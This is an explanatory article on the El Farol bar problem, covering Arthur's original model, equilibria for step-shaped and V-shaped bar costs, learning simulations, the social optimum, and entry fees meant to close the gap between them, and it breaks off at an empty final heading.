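# The El Farol bar problem: how many should go, and what a mediator's advice can achieve

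## What is the El Farol bar problem?

The El Farol bar problem is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Each member of a group must choose, without consulting the others, whether to go to a bar for the evening. The bar is worth the trip only if the right number of people turn up, and nobody can know beforehand how many will. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based the problem on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. He remarked that it also applies to lunch rooms at noon. Kets, in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, treats it as one case of the wider question of how people divide a scarce resource.

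In the original story, 100 people decide every week whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more than 60. The rule does not cover an expectation of exactly 60, which later authors usually count as uncrowded. The people do not communicate or make agreements. Earlier visits do not change anyone's taste for the next one, and everyone knows only the attendance in past weeks.

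### Why a shared forecast defeats itself

Each person's decision then depends on how many people they expect to attend. Suppose the last five attendance figures were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, from oldest to newest. These end a series that Arthur uses as an illustration. One person might predict that next week will be like last week, so 35, and go. Another might suspect a five-week cycle, predict 76, and stay at home. A third might expect attendance to be as far above 50 as it was below 50 last week, predict 65, and also stay at home. All three predictions are reasonable, and the figures give no reason to prefer one.

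If all 100 people use the rule "same as last week", they all predict 35, so they all go and attendance is 100. The following week they all predict 100 and nobody goes. The week after that they all predict 0 and everyone goes again. If they all use the rule that mirrors last week's figure around 50, they predict 65 and stay home. Attendance is 0, so they predict 100 the next week and stay home again, and this repeats every week. Whatever the rule, a shared forecast below 60 makes all 100 people go and one above 60 makes them all stay home, so the forecast is wrong either way. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later account of the idea, Arthur compares this to the Liar's Paradox, the sentence that is false if it is true.

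The argument has one gap, and much of the later theory builds on it. In *Fair and Efficient Solutions to the Santa Fe Bar Problem*, Farago, Greenwald and Hall value going to an uncrowded bar at +1, going to a crowded one at −1, and staying home at 0. If a person believes the bar will be uncrowded with probability p, going is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. If everyone shares a p above one half, everyone goes and the bar is certain to be crowded. If everyone shares a p below one half, no one goes and the bar is certain to be empty. A shared belief can therefore survive only if p is exactly one half, because people are then indifferent between going and staying home and need not all do the same thing.

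Arthur meant this "toy problem" to show economists that deduction alone can fail to tell a rational person what to do, and that people in that position will end up with different expectations. His own answer was a computer experiment in which simulated people switched among rules of thumb. Average attendance settled near 60.

The El Farol problem is a special case of a model that Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg published in 1988, in a chapter on "computational ecologies", systems in which many independent agents compete for computing resources. As Youssefmir and Huberman restate the model in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, each agent repeatedly picks one of two resources, and a resource's value depends on the share of agents using it. In the bar problem, the two resources are the bar and home, and the value of home never changes. It is fair to credit Huberman and Hogg with the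 general problem, but the bar version added the threshold of 60 and the emphasis on forecasts that prove wrong because people act on them.

### The terms of the game

A *player* is anyone with a choice to make, and a *cost* measures how bad the result is for that player, with boredom, discomfort and money on one scale. Many authors write about enjoyment instead of cost, which only reverses the sign. Subtracting each of Farago and colleagues' payoffs from 1 gives a cost of 0 for an uncrowded evening at the bar, 1 for an evening at home and 2 for a crowded evening at the bar.

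A *pure strategy* is a definite choice to go or to stay home. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each option. For example, a player might roll a ten-sided die and go if it lands on any number from one to six. If all 100 people do this, attendance averages 60 but is usually a few people above or below that.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Equally long checkout queues in a supermarket are close to one, since no shopper can save time by changing lanes. At a bar with room for 60, one equilibrium has exactly 60 people going and 40 staying home. Each of the 60 has a good evening and would lose it by staying home. If one of the 40 went too, they would be the 61st guest and the bar would be crowded. An equilibrium need not be fair, and this one is unfair to the 40 who stay home. It also need not be good for the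 group.

*Congestion* occurs when each additional user makes a resource worse for the others, as with fishing grounds or network bandwidth. A driver joining a busy motorway considers the delay she will face but ignores the delay she causes the drivers behind her. The *social cost*, the sum of all players' costs, includes both delays. With the costs of 0, 1 and 2 above, 60 guests and 40 people at home have a social cost of 40. If one more person goes to the bar, the social cost rises to 61 × 2 + 39 = 161. That person's own cost rises by only 1, and the other 120 falls on the 60 guests already there.

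In that example, one person's choice can change the outcome of the whole evening. The *large-population model* (or "nonatomic" model) describes situations with so many players that no single one changes the crowd, such as a motorway that carries 50,000 cars a day. Attendance becomes a share x between 0 and 1, and each player can treat x as given when comparing the bar with home. Chance also matters less as the number of players grows. If every player goes with probability 0.6, the share that goes typically differs from 0.6 by about five percentage points among 100 players, and by about a twentieth of a point among a million.

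### Three kinds of bar

The original story leaves open how the evening gets worse as people arrive, and authors have filled this in differently.

The simplest payoff is a step, in which the bar is equally pleasant for any attendance up to its capacity and equally unpleasant for any attendance beyond it. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, still start from this version before they let the bar set its own prices: a guest gains a fixed amount U if attendance is within capacity and loses a fixed amount if it is not, and staying at home is worth 0. The step can be small, since Arthur noted in the preprint of the 1994 paper that the evening need not differ much above and below 60. But a step is a crude model of a night out, because it makes five guests as good as 59 and 61 as bad as 100.

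A second possibility is that the payoff falls steadily as the crowd grows, so each person does best alone. Youssefmir and Huberman call such a resource competitive. In one of their examples, the payoff falls in a straight line from 7 for a lone user to 4 when everybody uses the resource. This model suits a road or a shared computer.

The assumption that a smaller crowd is always better does not suit a bar well, because few people go to a bar to sit alone. David Easley and Jon Kleinberg made this point in a 2010 textbook on networks, which Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013) quote as motivation for *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*. The quoted passage discusses externalities, the effects that one person's choice has on others. Congestion is a negative externality. A telephone network has a positive one, since each new subscriber makes it more useful to the rest. Many real situations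 have both: "some level of participation by others is good, but too much is bad." Easley and Kleinberg suggest that El Farol might be most enjoyable with a reasonable crowd of up to 60. Their other example is a social media site on weak servers, which is dull with a small audience and slow with a very large one.

Other authors have used payoffs that peak at an intermediate level of use. In the main example of Youssefmir and Huberman, one resource is worth 4 to its first user, about 6.3 when two thirds of the agents use it, and about 5.7 when all of them do. Farago and colleagues end their paper with a model in which each townsperson has a favourite attendance and enjoys the bar less the further the actual attendance is from it. Mitsche and colleagues replaced such curves with two straight lines that form a V. This made the game simple enough to solve exactly, and to calculate exactly what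 can be achieved by a mediator, a trusted party who can advise players but not compel them.

The shape of the cost matters beyond realism because it determines whether guests can help each other by coming. Someone has to come early to a V-shaped bar, and those early guests help the others by coming, which no guest ever does at a step bar or a rising-cost bar.

### The V-shaped cost

In the V-shaped model the share x of players who go determines the cost f(x) that each of them bears:

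f(x) = c − s1·x, for x from 0 up to c/s1

f(x) = s2·(x − c/s1), for x from c/s1 up to 1

Staying at home always costs 1, whatever the others do. The three parameters are positive numbers, and c must be smaller than s1.

The first parameter, c, is the cost of going to an empty bar. Staying home costs 1, so if c is 2, going alone is twice as bad as staying home, and if c is below 1, even an empty bar is better than staying home. Each additional hundredth of the population that goes lowers the cost of going by s1/100, until the share reaches c/s1, the *ideal crowd*, where going costs nothing. Because c is smaller than s1, the ideal crowd is always less than the whole population. Beyond that share the bar becomes crowded, and each additional hundredth raises the cost by s2/100.

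At some point the crowded bar may become exactly as bad as staying at home. Setting s2·(b − c/s1) equal to 1 and solving for b gives this *break-even crowd*:

b = c/s1 + 1/s2

If b is greater than 1, going to the bar is better than staying home even when everyone goes. If c is greater than 1, going also costs exactly 1 at a smaller share, (c − 1)/s1. At that share the bar is still emptier than guests would like, but there is just enough company to make going as good as staying home.

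Setting the cost of staying at 1 only chooses the unit of cost. Suppose that people would pay 20 dollars to avoid a dull evening at home and 40 dollars to avoid an empty bar, and that the slopes in dollars are 45 and 200. Dividing all four numbers by 20 gives a cost of staying of 1, with c = 2, s1 = 2.25 and s2 = 10. Every comparison between going and staying has the same result as before, and the ideal crowd is the same share, since 40/45 equals 2/2.25. Mitsche and colleagues prove that the ratios they use to judge a mediator also stay the same, because dividing all costs by the same number does not change their ratios.

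Mitsche and colleagues assume that going to an ideally filled bar, the lowest point of the V-shaped cost function, costs exactly zero. Changing the unit of cost cannot turn a positive minimum into zero. Adding the same fixed cost to going and to staying at home would not change any player's decision, but it would bring the ratios between the costs of bad and good outcomes closer to 1. Very large ratios in this model therefore depend partly on the assumption that the minimum cost is zero.

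### Two bars in numbers

Two examples show how much V-shaped bars can differ. Example A has c = 2, s1 = 2.25 and s2 = 10, which Mitsche and colleagues use in their plots. Example B is invented and has c = 2, s1 = 8 and s2 = 2. An empty room is equally unpleasant in both because c is the same.

| Share who go, x | Cost of going in A | Cost of going in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
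| 0.25 | 1.44 | 0 (ideal crowd) |
| 0.444 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 1.00 (break-even crowd) |
| 0.889 | 0 (ideal crowd) | 1.28 |
| 0.989 | 1.00 (break-even crowd) | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.50 |

A is a dance hall in a town of 900 people. Going is worse than staying at home until 400 people have come. The evening is perfect at 800 guests, then quickly gets worse. At 890, going is no better than staying at home, and with all 900 there it is slightly worse.

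B is a small pub. In the same town, 113 guests are enough to make it better than staying home, and 225 is the ideal number. Beyond that it gets worse gradually, until at 675 guests, three times the ideal number, it is no better than staying home.

The large-population model ignores one guest's effect on any other guest but keeps the total effect on all of them, as the dance hall shows. With 800 people inside, one more guest raises the cost for each of them by 10/900, or about 0.01, which nobody would notice. Summed over the 800, the harm is almost 9, as much as nine people's evenings at home. In a town of nine million, the effect on any one guest would be ten thousand times smaller, but ten thousand times as many guests would feel it, so the sum would still be almost 9.

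## What happens when nobody gives advice?

Without advice, each player can only guess what the others will do. Game theorists look for stable patterns of choices, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. At a step bar with 100 possible guests and room for 60, the stable patterns in pure strategies all have exactly 60 people going. If fewer went, someone at home would do better by going, and if more went, someone at the bar would do better by staying home.

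Any 60 players can be the ones who go, so the number of these pure equilibria is the number of ways to choose the guests. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, gives it as N!/(C!(N − C)!) for N players and a capacity of C, which is about 1.4 × 10²⁸ for 100 players and 60 places. Each of these equilibria has a social cost of 40, the lowest possible. But the players are identical, they cannot talk, and each would prefer to be one of the 60. As Kets remarks, classical game theory assumes that players will coordinate on some equilibrium, yet it is far from clear that they would, even if they faced the problem every Thursday.

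### When everyone randomises

Since nothing distinguishes one player from another, they might all use the same mixed strategy. With payoffs of +1 for an uncrowded evening, −1 for a crowded one and 0 for staying home, a player is willing to randomise only if both kinds of evening are equally likely. So q, the probability that at most 59 of the other 99 players go, has to be one half. If each of the others goes with probability p, then

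q = Σ C(99, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)⁹⁹⁻ᵐ, summed over m from 0 to 59,

where C(99, m) is the number of ways to choose m people out of 99. As p rises from 0 to 1, q falls steadily from 1 to 0, so it passes one half only once, at p ≈ 0.601. Whitehead proves that the step game always has exactly one equilibrium of this kind.

Attendance then averages about 60, but going is worth 0 on average, the same as staying home, so the players gain nothing from the bar. It is uncrowded in about 53 weeks out of 100, but more people go in the crowded weeks, so the guests' bad evenings exactly cancel the good ones.

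The players could do better with a different shared probability. Bell (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*, used almost the same payoffs and found that the best shared probability is about 0.5. The bar would then be crowded in only about two weeks out of 100, and the average payoff would be about 0.48. This is not an equilibrium, because anyone who knew that the others were going only about half the time would go every week.

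There are also equilibria in between. Suppose 20 regulars always go and the other 80 players each toss a fair coin. A coin-tosser who goes finds the bar uncrowded if at most 39 of the other 79 coin-tossers come, which has probability exactly one half, so she is indifferent between going and staying home. A regular has a slightly better chance, about 0.54, so she strictly prefers to go. Bell states that no asymmetric mixed equilibria exist, but the argument covers only cases in which everybody randomises. Whitehead's count includes equilibria that combine regulars and randomisers.

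### Why the step fails in a very large town

In the large-population model, a step cost can leave the game with no equilibrium. Suppose going costs 0 when the share of people who go is at most 0.6, and 2 when it is higher. If the share is at most 0.6, everyone at home would rather go, since one more guest does not change the share. If it is above 0.6, every guest would rather be at home. With 100 players, by contrast, the 40 at home stayed there because any one of them would have been the 61st guest and pushed the share above 0.6.

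Randomising does not help. In any finite town, attendance varies a little by chance, and in the mixed equilibrium this puts it above the step about half the time. The large-population model removes that variation.

The same difficulty arises in research on traffic. *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (2021) proves that equilibria exist when costs change continuously with people's choices, and gives a counterexample in which costs jump. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) adopts a fix that Bernstein and Smith developed for step-shaped road tolls in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs*. Under this fix, a person considering a switch looks at the cost just after a vanishingly small group has made the same switch. In the bar problem, when the share of people who go is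 exactly 0.6, each guest has a cost of 0, but someone at home would expect a cost of 2 from going and therefore stays home. So 0.6 becomes an equilibrium again, provided that a bar filled exactly to capacity counts as uncrowded.

### The equilibria of a V-shaped bar

The V-shaped cost has no jump, so it does not need the repair. Its equilibria follow from comparing f(x), the cost of going, with the cost of 1 for staying home:

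- Nobody goes. This is an equilibrium if c, the cost of an empty bar, is at least 1.
- A share (c − 1)/s1 goes, if c is greater than 1. This is the smaller of the two crowds at which going costs exactly 1.
- The break-even crowd b goes, if b is no more than 1.
- Everyone goes. This is an equilibrium if f(1), the cost of going when the whole population is there, is no more than 1.

The small crowd (c − 1)/s1 is unstable. In dance hall A it is 400 people out of 900. If 410 come one week, going costs about 0.98, less than staying home, so more people will want to come the next week. If only 390 come, going costs about 1.03 and people will drop out. If people adjust gradually, a crowd smaller than 400 therefore shrinks to nothing, and a larger one grows to the break-even crowd. That crowd is stable because extra guests make the hall worse than home, so some of them leave.

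| | Dance hall A | Pub B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty bar | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Tipping point, (c − 1)/s1 | 0.444 | 0.125 |
| Break-even crowd, b | 0.989 | 0.75 |
| Cost of going if everyone goes, f(1) | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Is "everyone goes" an equilibrium? | no | no |
| Cost per player in every equilibrium | 1 | 1 |

The last row holds in general. In any equilibrium where some people go and others stay, both choices must have the same cost, and staying costs 1. If nobody goes, everyone's cost is also 1. Only the equilibrium in which everybody goes can have a lower cost, f(1) each. Mitsche and colleagues conclude that the best Nash equilibrium costs min(1, f(1)) per player. If f(1) is 1 or more, as in both examples, the best equilibrium is no better than everyone staying home. Yet with 800 people in the dance hall and 100 at home, the average cost would be only 0.11 per player.

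At the step bar, the evening stayed good for the 60 guests because one more person would have spoiled it for everyone, including that person. At a V-shaped bar, the evening gets worse gradually, so people keep arriving as long as going is even slightly better than staying home.

Making the bar bigger may not help either. If the owner of pub B expands it enough to lower the crowding rate s2 from 2 to 1.5, the break-even crowd grows from 675 guests to 825, but everyone's cost is still 1. The rate must fall below 4/3 for going to be better than staying home even when the whole town goes. At s2 = 1, for example, everyone goes and each person's cost is 0.75. For dance hall A, the corresponding limit is s2 = 9, not far below its actual rate of 10.

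*The El Farol Problem Revisited* (Böhm, 2015) analyses a similar bar with a finite number of players. The tipping point is then no longer a pure equilibrium, because a 401st guest at the dance hall would make going slightly better than staying home, so someone would always want to be that guest. The only remaining pure equilibria are the empty bar and, apart from ties, a single crowd size, the largest at which guests are no worse off than at home. The dance hall has a tie, since 889 and 890 guests are both equilibria. With 889, the guests together save the equivalent of about ten evenings at home, out of a total cost of 900, so the finite town recovers about one per cent of what is lost in the large-population model.

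Böhm also uses the possibility of an empty bar to challenge Arthur's argument that a shared forecast defeats itself. When going alone is worse than staying home, a shared forecast that nobody will come keeps everybody home, so it is correct. Böhm finds that this is the only forecasting rule that is always exactly right if everyone uses it. Every player could deduce it, so in this case the problem has a deductive solution.

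### Arthur's competing predictors

Arthur wanted to know what people would do if they had no way of calculating an equilibrium. He wrote several dozen rules for forecasting attendance, such as "same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", copied them many times, and dealt 6, 12 or 23 of them at random to each of 100 simulated people. After that, nothing in the simulation was random. Each person tracked the accuracy of their rules and followed the currently most accurate one, going to the bar if it predicted fewer than 60 people.

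Average attendance settled at about 60. On average, 40 per cent of the rules in use predicted attendance above 60 and the other 60 per cent predicted attendance below it, although individual rules kept moving in and out of use. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its shape while its trees change. Regular cycles did not last, because people who detected one acted on it and so broke it. A lopsided set of forecasts could not last either. If 70 per cent of people predicted a full bar for a while, only 30 would come, and the rules that predicted about 30 would gain credibility.

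The average attendance of 60 is weaker evidence of clever learning than it seems. Challet, Marsili and Ottino argue in *Shedding light on El Farol* that this average follows from the law of large numbers for a very general set of strategies, and that even agents with no intelligence reach it. The split in the forecasts isn't additional evidence, because whoever predicts fewer than 60 goes, so the split just reflects attendance.

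Arthur also pointed out that this result fails if every available rule predicts fewer than 60, because everyone then goes every week. Polenakis and colleagues stress the need for diverse rules, which stop attendance from locking into wasteful cycles. In *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Cohen and Restrepo (2023) examine how people choose the best of their rules, which varies between published versions of the experiment. Attendance can get permanently stuck too high or too low. Cohen and Restrepo make this less likely, and the weekly swings smaller, by letting the stock of rules evolve.

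### Does the simulation reach an equilibrium?

In *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, Zambrano (2004) ran Arthur's original program for 10,000 weeks. Mean attendance was 59.07 and the median was exactly 60. The standard deviation was 12.8 and did not shrink over time. Zambrano set out to explain these figures with ordinary game theory.

The explanation replaces the attendance game, in which players choose to go or stay, with a *prediction game*. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 and loses one point for each unit of difference between that number and the attendance, which is the number of other players who named a figure below 60. This game has no pure equilibrium, because everyone would have to name the same number, and that number would be wrong. If it were below 60, everyone would attend, and if it were 60 or more, nobody would.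 The game does have mixed equilibria, and in all of them the median attendance is 60 and the mean is within one of 60.

Some confusion in the literature comes from mixing up the two games. The attendance game has 1.4 × 10²⁸ pure equilibria, but *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, for example, describes the bar problem as having none, which is true only of the prediction game.

Zambrano connects the simulation to the prediction game in three steps. First, acting on the rule with the best record is equivalent to giving the best reply to past attendance, with recent weeks weighted most heavily. Second, players who do this produce, in the long run, a distribution of attendance that fits a correlated equilibrium, a pattern that could also arise from private advice that nobody gains by ignoring. Third, Zambrano argues that the correlated equilibria of the prediction game give the same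 attendance as its Nash equilibria, all of which are mixed. That would explain why attendance keeps fluctuating although no simulated person chooses at random.

The simulation's mean and median attendance fit a mixed equilibrium well, but its fluctuations are too large. If 100 people choose independently and about 59 go on average, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 4.9, whatever their individual probabilities. The program's was 12.8, more than twice that, so its simulated people's choices must often have moved together. The last step of the proof compares only the chance that attendance is at most 60, which does not determine the spread. Busy weeks also tended to be followed by quiet ones. Zambrano counted 7,901 crossings of the median, where a random order would give about 5,000. The simulation therefore resembles a mixed equilibrium in where attendance is centred and in never settling,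 but in little else.

Zambrano's reply to Arthur's claim that the problem has no deductive solution does not depend on this fit. Players can all hold the same correct forecast if it gives probabilities for attendance, but not if it predicts a definite number. Each mixed equilibrium provides such a forecast of probabilities. One can also argue that identical players who reason identically should choose the same strategy, and the only shared strategy that is an equilibrium in the attendance game is to go with probability 0.601.

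So Arthur's claim is too strong, but part of it holds. A player who believes that the others are using that strategy is indifferent between going and staying home, so deduction gives her no positive reason to use it too. Zambrano also avoids claiming that the simulated people learn to predict one another, that their beliefs settle, or that they start to randomise.

### Learners who sort themselves

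Whitehead gets a very different result using a model of *reinforcement learning* by the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, in which people make no forecasts and repeat what has worked well for them. Each player has an urn of green and red balls. Every week she draws one, goes if it is green and stays home if it is red, then puts it back and adds more balls of the same colour in proportion to how good her evening was.

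Whitehead proves that play converges with probability one to a pure equilibrium if all payoffs are positive and every urn starts with both colours. With 100 players and 60 places, the same 60 people end up going practically every week, and the other 40 practically never go. This outcome is efficient. The bar is full but never crowded, and the social cost falls to 40.

The proof relies on the bar game having a *potential function*, a number that rises whenever one player changes her choice to her own advantage. On average, the learners' adjustments raise this number until play reaches a resting point. The mixed equilibria are also resting points, but unstable ones. If one player becomes slightly more likely to go, the others have slightly less reason to go, and as they hold back, she has still more reason to go. Small chance changes therefore grow until the players settle into fixed habits.

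Bell's simulations show the same instability. In 25 runs with 30 learners who all started with a 0.60 probability of going, the average stayed near the bar's capacity under most conditions, while the individual probabilities soon moved away from 0.60. But sorting can take a very long time, and early luck matters a great deal. In one pair of runs, a single reinforcement learner faced 29 players with fixed habits, and a difference of about 0.00001 in her initial probability grew to about 0.72 after 10,000 rounds.

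These learners differ from Arthur's in several assumptions, the most important of which concerns a player's own effect on the crowd. Suppose 60 people went last night. A player who stayed home and looks only at the total will conclude that she should have gone, forgetting that she would have been the 61st guest. Arthur's and Zambrano's players ignore their own effect in this way, so they cannot settle into a stable split with 60 going and 40 staying home. An urn learner does not calculate her effect either, but when she goes, her payoff depends on a crowd that already includes her.

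Arthur's people reward accurate forecasts, and the same forecasting rule may send a person to the bar one week and keep her home the next, whereas people in the urn model reinforce the choice to go or stay, so a habit can form. As the urns fill up, each evening also changes the probabilities less, which lets behaviour settle. In Arthur's program the latest weeks always keep their weight. What people are told about attendance seems to matter less, since Whitehead says the result extends to players who learn the figures even when they stay home.

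Research on the *minority game*, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang derived from El Farol in 1997, also suggests that a player's own effect on the outcome matters. In this game, an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. According to Zambrano's survey, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina found that players converge to Nash equilibria when they take their own effect into account, but not when they ignore it. Other simulations found that players use the two sides most efficiently when the pool of forecasting rules is moderate in size.

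Whitehead's theorem covers the step bar, where the town gains a lot when people settle into fixed habits. In dance hall A the town would gain almost nothing, because learning can only affect which equilibrium it reaches, and every pure equilibrium leaves it about as badly off as having no dance hall. In these equilibria the hall is either empty or has 889 or 890 guests.

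## What share of the population should go?

In every equilibrium, the average cost per player is 1 in both the town with dance hall A and the town with pub B, the same as if neither place existed. To measure this waste, suppose a planner could decide how many people go. The *social optimum* is the lowest social cost the planner could reach, and y* is the share of the population the planner would send to reach it.

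### Finding the best share

If a share x goes, each guest bears a cost of f(x) and everyone else bears 1. The cost per player is therefore

S(x) = x·f(x) + 1 − x = 1 − x·(1 − f(x)).

The second form starts with the cost of everyone staying home, 1 per person, and subtracts what the guests save by going out.

The formula for f changes at the ideal crowd, c/s1, so the search has two parts. Below the ideal crowd, f(x) is c − s1·x, which gives

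S(x) = 1 + (c − 1)·x − s1·x².

The x² term is negative, so the graph of S is an arch and its lowest point is at one of its ends. At the left end, the bar is empty and S is 1. At the right end, the bar has its ideal crowd and S is 1 − c/s1, which is lower. So the best share is at least the ideal crowd.

If c is greater than 1, the town's average cost rises before it falls as more people go. In the dance hall example, it peaks at 1.11 with 200 guests, who each bear a cost of 1.5. A planner who filled the hall gradually would make the town worse off at first, and the town would only be better off than with an empty hall after the 400th guest.

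Above the ideal crowd, going saves each guest 1 − s2·(x − c/s1), which equals s2·(b − x), where b is the break-even crowd. So

S(x) = 1 − s2·x·(b − x).

The product x·(b − x) is zero when x is 0 and when x is b, and it is largest halfway between them. The best share is therefore b/2, half the break-even crowd, provided that b/2 lies between the ideal crowd and the whole population. If b/2 is smaller than the ideal crowd, costs rise all the way from the ideal crowd upwards, and the planner should stop there. If b/2 is greater than 1, everyone should go. All three cases fit into one formula:

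y* = min(1, max(c/s1, b/2)).

Mitsche and colleagues state the same result as three separate cases in the first lemma of their paper. They also split the problem at the ideal crowd. They state without argument that the ideal crowd is the best share in the lower range, though this follows from the arch.

| Crowding rate | Share that should go, y* | Cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| s2 above s1/c | c/s1 | 1 − c/s1 |
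| s2 between 1/(2 − c/s1) and s1/c | b/2 | 1 − s2·b²/4 |
| s2 below 1/(2 − c/s1) | 1 | s2·(1 − c/s1) |

### When to stop sending people

The boundary between the first two rows depends on the effect of adding one more guest to an ideally filled bar. She avoids the cost of staying home, which is 1, but makes the evening slightly worse for everyone already there, for a total harm of s2·c/s1. If that harm is more than 1, the planner should leave her at home.

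At the dance hall the harm is 8.9, so the planner sends exactly the ideal crowd, y* = 8/9, or 800 people out of 900. Dictating attendance would cut the average social cost from 1 in equilibrium to 1/9, a reduction of almost 90 per cent.

At the pub the harm is only 0.5, so it is worth letting the room get somewhat crowded. The best share, b/2, is 0.375, which is 337 or 338 people, 50 per cent more than the ideal crowd of 225. Each guest then has a cost of 0.25, and the average for the town is about 0.719. Stopping at 225 would give an average of 0.75, so the extra guests lower it slightly. But even a planner with complete control removes only 28 per cent of the equilibrium cost, because most of the town still has to stay at home.

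The planner sends everyone when crowding hardly matters. For the pub, the crowding rate would have to be below about 0.57. For the dance hall, the limit is 0.9.

### What changes the answer

The next table compares the optimum with the busiest equilibrium for different pub crowding rates, with c fixed at 2 and s1 at 8.

| s2 | Share that should go | Cost per player | Share that goes in equilibrium | Cost per player |
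|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.609 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 (pub B) | 0.375 | 0.719 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1 |

As s2 rises, y* falls until it reaches the ideal crowd, then stays there. The optimal cost also stops rising at that point, because the planner no longer allows any crowding, so it doesn't matter how unpleasant crowding would be. For the dance hall this happens at s2 = 1.125, while the equilibrium cost keeps rising until s2 = 9.

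Raising s1 on its own lowers y*. Each guest then improves an empty room more, so the room reaches its best point with fewer people and has less space for the rest. If the pub's s1 doubles to 16, y* drops to 0.3125 and the optimal cost rises to 0.80. Mitsche and colleagues plot the same rise in cost for bars with c = 2 and s2 = 10.

If the cost of going to an empty pub, c, rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, y* rises to 0.5 and the optimal cost falls from 0.719 to 0.5. The optimal cost falls because the lowest point of the V is always zero, and a higher c with the same slope moves that point to the right, so the pub can hold twice as many people at zero cost. To make only the empty pub worse, one would have to raise s1 in proportion, which would keep the ideal crowd size the same. Neither y* nor the optimal cost would then change, since both depend on c and s1 only through their ratio.

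### The harm that guests ignore

A player deciding whether to go compares f(x), the cost of going, with 1, the cost of staying home. The planner also counts the harm to the other guests, which is s2·x when the crowd is larger than ideal. At the pub's optimum, f(x) is 0.25 and the harm is 0.75, which together equal the cost of staying home. In the busy equilibrium of 675 people, the last guest gains nothing by going and does 1.5 of harm to the others.

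Such a gap is normal in large-population games. *Social optimality and cooperation in nonatomic congestion games* (2004) proves that equilibria are optimal for all possible fixed costs only if the cost of each facility grows logarithmically with its number of users. An extra user then does the same total harm however many users there are. If the harm is also equal across facilities, people can ignore it and still choose correctly. In the bar game, guests affect one another and people at home affect nobody, so ignoring the harm biases everyone towards the bar once it is full.

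An entry charge can correct the bias. It has to make people indifferent between going and staying home when the share y* goes, so it must equal 1 − f(y*). The charge is 0.75 at the pub and 1 at the dance hall. It doesn't count as a social cost, because it only moves money from one person to another.

*A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll* (Hartman, 2009) tested this idea with a choice of roads. In each of ten sessions, 18 people (17 in one session) repeatedly chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 10 minutes for a single driver, plus one minute for every further driver. In equilibrium, 11 drivers should take the bridge, but five or six would minimise total travel time. The optimum is about half the equilibrium number, as at the pub, and for the same algebraic reason. Without a toll, an average of 10.88 drivers took the bridge. With a toll worth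 six minutes, the average was 5.65, and the average journey fell from 20.20 to 18.51 minutes, close to the minimum of 18.32. The toll always came in the second part of a session, but practice alone is unlikely to have halved bridge traffic that was already close to equilibrium.

### Where a charge falls short

A charge can do less for a V-shaped bar than for Hartman's bridge, because the bar, unlike the bridge, is not at its best when nearly empty. If nobody is at the pub, a person who goes alone bears a cost of 2 and now also pays the 0.75 charge, so everyone staying home remains an equilibrium. The charge even makes this equilibrium harder to leave, because it raises the tipping point from about 113 people to 197. A charge can also create this equilibrium where there was none. Suppose a pub has c = 0.5, s1 = 2 and s2 = 2. It has the same ideal crowd as pub B and needs the same charge. Without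 the charge, going there alone is better than staying home. With the charge, going alone costs 1.25, which is more than the cost of staying home.

Charging each guest exactly for the harm she does, and paying her when she helps, would not solve this either. The first guest has no one to help, so she would receive nothing. To make an empty room better than staying home, someone would have to pay the first arrivals at pub B more than 1 each, and could reduce the payment as the room filled.

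The charge of 1 at the dance hall also makes attendance unstable. With 800 guests, going and staying home are equally good. If one guest leaves, the hall is slightly too empty and going becomes worse than staying home, so more people leave, and attendance can fall to zero. A lower charge gives some protection. At 0.9, attendance settles at 809 and recovers from any drop that leaves more than 760 guests, but the average cost rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

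Farago and colleagues propose an entry fee whose proceeds are split equally among the people who stay home. This makes going more expensive and staying home more rewarding, so a smaller fee is enough: about 0.47 at the pub and 1/9 at the dance hall. Guests and non-guests then have the same cost, 0.719 in the pub's town and 0.111 in the dance hall's. The scheme also makes attendance at the dance hall much more stable. When a guest leaves, the pot shrinks and more people share it, so staying home gets worse faster than going does. Attendance returns to 800 from any level above 500, but an empty hall stays empty.

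Farago and colleagues designed the fee for people with different tastes. In their example, half of the 100 townspeople prefer a crowd of 50, a quarter prefer 25, and a quarter prefer 75. A fee of 0.5 brings in exactly the 50 people who prefer a crowd of 50, and everyone has a payoff of 0.5. A mayor who doesn't know people's tastes can search for the fee by changing it in small steps and reversing direction whenever the average payoff falls. In simulations with customers who learned by trial and error, both the fee and the average payoff came close to 0.5.

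### Bars that set their own prices

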